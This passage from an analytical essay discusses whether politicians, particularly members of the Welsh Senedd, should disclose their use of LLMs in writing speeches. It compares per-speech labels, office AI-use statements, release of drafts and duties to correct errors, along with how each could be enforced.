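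Federal candidates produced measurably less AI-generated content under the laws (a difference of −0.035). But only 18 of the 956 federal candidates the researchers set out to cover ran in a year other than 2024, which leaves very few for a before-and-after comparison within a state. In a separate analysis, candidates under disclosure laws produced slightly more AI-generated content, and those under prohibitions produced about 15 percent more. Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't show that the laws caused any change.

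There was little reason to expect these laws to reduce ordinary AI-written text. Oregon's law, for example, covers deceptive recordings, so a candidate there could have an LLM write an entire website, disclose nothing and still comply. The missing disclosures therefore don't show that candidates broke the law, and the researchers did not try to judge which content was deceptive.

### Norms for speechwriters, journalists and academics

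Gueorguieva and colleagues disclose at the end of their paper that they used two Claude models to help write code, and one of them, Opus 5.5, to correct grammar and make sentences clearer. They name the tools, the versions and the tasks, which is more detail than the IPU wants on parliamentary documents.

Statements disclosing AI use are normal in academic publishing. Suvanto and colleagues note that some journals and news organisations require authors to disclose how they used AI and which models. In academic publishing, this requirement extends the rules for human contributors. Researchers are supposed to credit the people who helped them, and most regard hidden ghostwriting as unethical. Journalists also work under bylines and are expected to say where their information came from. Neither profession follows its AI rules perfectly. Newspapers seldom disclose AI-generated articles, and Gueorguieva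 and colleagues cite research that found journals' policies had not curbed the growth of AI-assisted writing.

Politics has no similar custom of crediting human help, so the IPU's advice is stricter about help from software than help from people. An MP need not disclose that an aide wrote an entire motion, but an MP who writes a motion and has an LLM correct the grammar should name the LLM and its version.

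Politicians' newspaper articles have the same problem. An aide might draft an article with an LLM for the politician to sign. If the newspaper's AI policy covers guest contributors, the politician would have to disclose the LLM's role, but probably not the aide's.

The EU's rule comes closer to treating speechwriters and LLMs alike. A politician must label an LLM's draft unless someone has reviewed it and taken responsibility for it, but never has to credit a speechwriter. That difference is easier to defend than the IPU's, because a speechwriter has to think about a draft while writing it, whereas an LLM's unreviewed draft may reach the public before anyone has considered whether it is true.

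## Would more disclosure help voters?

More disclosure would probably help voters a little, depending on what politicians had to disclose. Listeners would learn almost nothing from a label such as "AI helped with this speech". A published account of how an office writes its speeches would be more informative and take less work than labelling every speech. Neither form of disclosure would stop a politician from reading out something false, so voters would also need a reliable way to get errors corrected.

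### What voters could gain

Voters seem to object more to AI writing when politicians use it than when other people do. *Should MPs be using AI in the House of Commons?* (Wilson, 2026) reports polling for *The Economist* in which British voters "strenuously disapprove" of politicians using AI to write, but are happy for marketers, assistants and even teachers to do it.

If labels were honest, voters could discount the labelled speeches and treat the others as evidence of commitment, as detailed speeches used to be. Politicians who write their own speeches would gain most, since they can't currently prove that they do. A spokesperson for Canada's prime minister says that neither the prime minister nor his staff use AI to generate what he says in the House of Commons, but people outside the office cannot check this.

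Disclosure might also make politicians check their drafts, because critics will probably read a labelled speech more closely. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. When Röttger and colleagues warned writers that AI tends to distort opinions, the writers didn't reliably edit more. A label could even make politicians more careless by giving them an excuse in advance. Bill Oliver could have told the New Brunswick Assembly that AI had helped him and still read out the chatbot's remarks. The National's *The most overrated AI question asked of politicians* treats that carelessness as the real reason to worry about his case. The EU's rule encourages checking more directly, since politicians can avoid the label by having someone review the text.

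Politicians also have a selfish reason to disclose. In the experiments on trust, participants were less harsh on people who admitted using AI than on people whom someone else exposed. Allen thinks clear declarations would protect the reputation of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, as well as the reputations of its members.

### What a label would miss

Politicians don't usually label speeches that their aides write. Allen grants that before ChatGPT, many Welsh members just read out what a busy researcher had put in front of them. If voters learn that a chatbot drafted one member's speech, but not that a party office drafted another's, they may wrongly conclude that the second member did more of the thinking.

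This inconsistency could justify telling voters about human writers too. In Wales, the Senedd (2026) already suggests in its guidance on the members' code of conduct that it may be prudent to indicate when staff have written a social media post in a member's name. A parliament could extend that advice to speeches, though few politicians would welcome it.

A label also can't show whether the speaker means the words. Members would have to label an argument drafted by an LLM even if they believed it, but they could give an insincere speech without a label if they wrote it themselves.

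Then there is the cost to honest users. Suppose that admitting AI use costs a politician 6 points of approval, getting caught costs 15 and hiding it successfully costs nothing. A politician who cares only about approval will hide it whenever the chance of getting caught is below

6 / 15 = 40%.

These numbers are invented, but they follow the order the experiments found. For most politicians the real chance of getting caught is probably well below 40 percent, so a voluntary system would mostly penalise honest politicians. When the Irish news site The Journal asked members of the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, whether they used AI in their work, only four said yes. Three of them used it for administrative tasks and thought nobody should use it to draft speeches. Perhaps few of the others used it, or they preferred not to say.

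Labels also become less informative as they become more common. Suppose that of 100 speeches, 20 are AI-written, 60 are AI-assisted and 20 involve no AI. If any use of AI requires a label, 80 speeches will have one. Since 20 of those 80 are AI-written, seeing a label raises the chance that a speech is AI-written only from 20 percent to 25 percent. A rule that covered only AI-written speeches would identify all 20 if everyone complied. If half of those 20 speakers didn't label their speeches, 10 of the 90 unlabelled speeches would be AI-written, or about 11 percent.

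### Four designs

Parliaments could choose among at least four approaches:

| Design | What voters learn | What it costs | How politicians could evade it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label on each speech | That an LLM wrote the speech, and perhaps from what material | Speaking time or a line in the official record, and some trust in those who comply | Say nothing, or label every speech so that the labels mean little | An investigator who can see the drafts |
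| A published statement of how each office uses AI | How the office usually works, but not how it wrote a particular speech | Perhaps an hour every few months | Write something vague, or ignore what staff do on their own accounts | Journalists, former staff and a standards commissioner |
| Release of prompts and drafts | Who supplied the arguments and what the politician changed | Hours spent removing private details, and more guarded staff | Use a private account, delete chats, or write a respectable prompt afterwards | Any reader, but only if the file is complete |
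| No label, but a duty to take questions and correct errors | Whether the politician understands the speech, and which claims were wrong | Debating time and research | Refuse interruptions, or correct an error where few people will see it | Anyone who can look up the facts |

A label is the only one of these that reliably reaches listeners while they are making up their minds. It is also awkward to deliver, because a ten-second announcement would take up a twelfth of a two-minute speech. The label could appear in the official record instead, but people in the chamber would miss it.

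Prompts and drafts provide the best evidence of how a politician used AI. They can show whether a member typed two pages of notes or a single line. But publishing them would require far more openness than anyone expects about a conversation with a speechwriter. It would also discourage members from asking an LLM for the strongest objections to their own bills, which is one of its better uses, because their opponents could read the answers. Offices could keep these records and show them only to an investigator, which would preserve most of their value as evidence.

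The duty to answer and correct applies equally to human and AI drafts. Wales has already adopted part of it in the Senedd's revised code, which requires members to correct an inaccurate statement at the earliest opportunity. In the guidance's example, a member who says £60,000 instead of £600,000 and promptly corrects it has little to fear from a complaint. Local Government Lawyer reports that a Senedd committee also proposed formal "correction notices", which would require members to publish the correction as prominently as the original error. Ignoring a notice would breach the code. Britain's House of Commons relies more on its members' conscience. In the *Speaker's Statement*, the Speaker tells members to correct mistakes as soon as possible but regrets having no power to police their accuracy.

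Corrections mostly deal with claims that other people can check. If a minister tells nurses an invented story about his father in a hospital corridor, opponents can't check it. A speech can also be accurate throughout yet contain none of the speaker's own thinking.

The office statement seems the best of the three forms of disclosure for routine use, because it takes little effort and can cover human writers as well as AI. It works better alongside a duty to correct errors than in place of one.

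### What Wales has considered

In June 2025 Elin Jones, then the Senedd's presiding officer, told members that she had started playing a game in her head, trying to work out whether AI had generated the speeches she was hearing. She thought she might have caught one in the previous two or three weeks.

That November two members, Hannah Blythyn of Labour and Adam Price of Plaid Cymru, attended a conference in Kuala Lumpur about parliaments and AI. Afterwards, their *Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future* suggested that the Senedd's code of conduct could set clear expectations for members' use of AI. Blythyn chaired the Standards of Conduct Committee, which was revising the code at the time.

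Blythyn returned to the subject on 18 March 2026, in a short debate about cynicism in politics. She called for "clear guardrails and guidelines" on members' use of AI and said they should be open about it, according to the Senedd's official record, *Y Cyfarfod Llawn* (2026). She asked whether members should "have to make clear when AI is used" in dealings with the public, and what the limits should be. Her examples were chatbots that replace members at advice surgeries, where constituents bring their problems, or that contribute in committee.

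Allen describes Hannah Blythyn's remarks as advocating clear declarations of use. That is a fair account of their direction, but Blythyn raised the requirement as a question, proposed no scheme and did not mention speeches. In her summary of the debate, Blythyn (2026) quotes the passage on guardrails and openness but leaves out the question. The minister who replied shared members' concerns about AI but discussed only misinformation and deepfakes.

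The Senedd approved the revised code on the day of the debate. Its guidance covers social media in some detail but doesn't mention AI. In its handover report, *Standards of Conduct Committee Legacy* (2026), the Senedd Standards of Conduct Committee recommended that the next committee consider how AI-generated content, deepfakes and impersonation may affect members' conduct, and whether the code needs updating. The recommendation comes in a passage about complaints over social media, so the next committee could follow it without discussing speeches. The report also listed correction notices as unfinished work.

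#### Allen's office statements

In September 2026, after the election, Allen made a more specific proposal that the Senedd require each member to submit a statement on how their office uses AI. His examples include not using it at all, using it for research but not speechwriting, using it as an editor, and using it "everywhere and for everything". The Senedd could publish the statements alongside the Register of Interests, which lists members' outside jobs, property and similar interests. Members could update their statements every few months as their views and habits changed.

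Allen isn't especially hostile to AI. His opinion of politicians who use it has softened over the past year, and he doesn't think Senedd speeches have obviously become worse. His main advice to politicians is "don't pretend that you're not using AI if you are". An office statement fits that advice because members must either describe their AI use honestly or lie in writing. They also don't have to disclose it in every speech, and if everyone has to file a statement, no member looks unusually suspicious for doing so.

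The categories need to be more precise, though. A member who uses an LLM "as an editor" might have it fix the spelling or rewrite every sentence. One government answer shows how vague such statements can be. In April 2026 an MP asked the Wales Office (2026), a British government department, whether it had used AI to help draft laws or policy in the previous 12 months. The department replied that officials across government most commonly use AI for research and to "check, critique, and otherwise interrogate drafts", but didn't specify what it had done itself.

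Four direct questions would work better. Who usually writes the first draft of a speech? Does that person use an LLM, and if so, what do they give it? Who checks the facts? Does the member read the speech beforehand? An office could answer them in a paragraph:

> A researcher uses an LLM to draft most speeches from the member's notes, and opens the source of every figure. The member edits every speech before giving it.

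Voters would learn more from this than from a label, and each sentence is specific enough for a former employee to contradict.

A member may also sign such a statement without knowing what their staff do. James Clyburn, a long-serving member of the US House of Representatives, recently told an interviewer that he hadn't known what ChatGPT was until about a week earlier, and that he relies on his staff to know about such things. A politician like him would have to ask the staff before signing, which might be one of the scheme's benefits.

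A bigger gap is that the members' code doesn't apply to ministers when they act exclusively in that role, yet Allen's detector flagged some of their prepared answers. The Welsh Government would need to publish its own statement to cover them.

### Proposals and replies elsewhere

Some politicians would restrict AI instead of disclosing it. The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026) describes a draft policy by Barry Andrews, an Irish member of the European Parliament. The policy restricts using AI to draft parliamentary speeches or decide how to vote, because Andrews considers speaking in parliament and deciding on legislation "essential elements of democracy". If politicians followed the policy, their speeches would need no label. But it would be just as hard to enforce as a disclosure rule, since someone would still have to find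 out who had used AI. According to the newspaper, Andrews drafted the policy with the assistance of AI. Readers can't tell from that phrase whether AI suggested a heading or wrote the policy, which is the usual weakness of a brief disclosure.

In November 2026 Roberta Metsola, the European Parliament's president, told members they must remain personally responsible for all legislative decisions, though she accepted that AI can help them draft amendments (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*).

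Researchers have called for more openness without specifying what form disclosure should take. Andrea McGlinchey, who worked on the study of British and Swedish parliamentary texts, said the results suggest a need for greater transparency (Edinburgh Napier University, 2026). The university also warns that undisclosed AI could erode trust, and cites a survey in which only 4 percent of people would trust AI to make decisions in government. But that survey was about decisions, so it is weak evidence of how people feel about politicians using words written by AI.

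The House of Commons has dealt with another AI problem without asking who used AI. The Spectator's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026) reports that written questions to ministers doubled in 2025 and that Commons clerks blamed AI. The general election in 2024, the comparison year, probably exaggerates the increase. According to the House of Commons Commission's *Written Questions* (2026), the Commons added a tool in May 2026 that finds earlier questions at least 80 percent similar to a new one, so that staff can review possible duplicates. A duplicate wastes officials' time whoever wrote it, so clerks don't need to know whether it came from AI. False claims in speeches are also a problem whoever wrote them. But when voters judge a speaker's effort and sincerity, part of what they want to know is how the speech was written.

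### Where would the threshold fall?

Any rule on labels has to specify how much AI use triggers one. Take a Welsh member who opposes the closure of a village school. She could use an LLM in four ways, and three possible rules would treat them differently:

| What the LLM does | Label for any AI use? | Label if the LLM supplied most of the wording? | Label if the LLM supplied main arguments? |
|---|---|---|---|
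| Corrects the grammar of her speech | Yes | No | No |
| Translates her Welsh speech into English | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drafts the speech from her detailed notes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Drafts the speech from one line | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first rule is simple, but it produces the flood of labels that give voters almost no information. The last comes closest to addressing many critics' objection that politicians are letting a machine do their thinking, but it is also the hardest to apply. If her notes mention long bus journeys and the LLM adds that small children will get home after dark, she and an investigator could disagree about whether that is a new argument.

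The middle rule is the most workable, because an investigator can compare the member's text with the LLM's. It also covers text that an LLM drafted from the member's notes, which can give readers a distorted impression of the writer too. The label should still mention the notes, because "An LLM drafted this from my notes" is fairer to the member than "AI-written" and only a little longer.

Translation deserves an exception. When a politician writes in Welsh and an LLM translates her words, the claims, their order and the examples are all hers. She can also publish the Welsh original so that bilingual readers can compare the two. The Senedd's record already prints translations beside the language that members used. Without the original, readers couldn't tell if the LLM had turned "might close" into "will close".

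Grammar correction would normally stay below the disclosure threshold, but what the LLM changes matters more than what it was asked to do. If a politician asks for corrected grammar and nearly every sentence comes back new, the LLM has written most of the text. A single altered word can also do more damage than a full rewrite. No sensible threshold would require a label for one word, so she still has to read the corrected version.

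An office statement avoids much of this difficulty because it can describe all four uses in ordinary language without sorting each speech into a category.

### Checking without relying on a detector

A detector's result can be a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't decide a case. Relying on a detector would also be unfair in Wales, because Pangram can't check Welsh, so only members who speak in English would face scrutiny.

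An investigation could begin with a complaint from staff, a quotation nobody can trace, a chatbot's remark left in a speech, or a series of speeches flagged as AI-written. The investigator would then ask the member how the office wrote the speech, and compare the answer with drafts, document histories and saved chats. This comparison would expose members who lied and protect those whose own style resembles AI writing, since someone who did write the speech would usually have early versions to show.

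In Wales, the Senedd Commissioner for Standards can already demand documents in any form, which should include chat logs. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. Destroying a document after the commissioner has required it is also an offence, but a member could delete a chat months before the request. A disclosure rule would therefore need to make offices keep the prompts and drafts for major speeches for a fixed period, perhaps a year.

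Office statements also fit the commissioner's role better than labels do. Complaints about what members say in the chamber go first to the presiding officer, who normally deals with conduct there. The commissioner could more easily treat a written statement published in a member's name as an ordinary question of honesty. The code doesn't cover how well members do their jobs, so the commissioner would judge whether the statement was true and leave the quality of the speeches to voters.

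Random checks could make hiding less attractive. The Senedd has had 96 members since the 2026 election. If the commissioner checked 12 offices a year, chosen at random, the chance that a given office would face at least one check in a four-year term would be

1 − (7/8)⁴ ≈ 41%.

In the earlier example, that is just enough to make honesty the better choice, if every check of a dishonest office catches the dishonesty. If a penalty doubled the loss from getting caught to 30 points, honesty would be the better choice once the chance of getting caught exceeded 20 percent, and six checks a year would give a 23 percent chance.

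Even six would be a lot of extra work, because the commissioner sent the standards committee about eight reports a year in the five years before the election (27 full reports on complaints and 12 that found no breach). Checking an AI statement should be quicker than investigating harassment, but the Senedd would have to pay for it, and many voters might prefer the commissioner to spend the time on harassment.

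Penalties should depend on whether the member was dishonest. A member who forgot to update a statement could correct it. A member who declared that the office never used AI while staff used it to generate a speech every week would deserve a formal sanction.

### Fewer prepared speeches

A parliament could also make disclosure less important by limiting the use of scripts, as Smith proposes for Canada. The chair can see whether a member is reading, so enforcing a ban would not require AI detectors or chat logs. Members who memorised an LLM's draft to get round the ban would at least have to become familiar with it.

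A ban would be hard on members who need a script, such as those who speak in a second language, have a stammer or a poor memory, or are new and nervous. Reading from a text also helps when exact figures matter. Parliament could make exceptions, as Canada's Speaker did in 1956, but members with a disability might then have to explain it to colleagues before they could use a script. Confident improvisers would also gain an advantage that has little to do with how well they represent their constituents.

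A milder reform would let every member read for part of their time, such as six minutes of a ten-minute slot, and require them to take questions from other members for the rest. Members who need a script could still make their case in full, but anyone who had not understood their script would struggle to defend it. Some members would find the questions harder than the speech, so the chair might let them pause, consult notes or answer in their first language.
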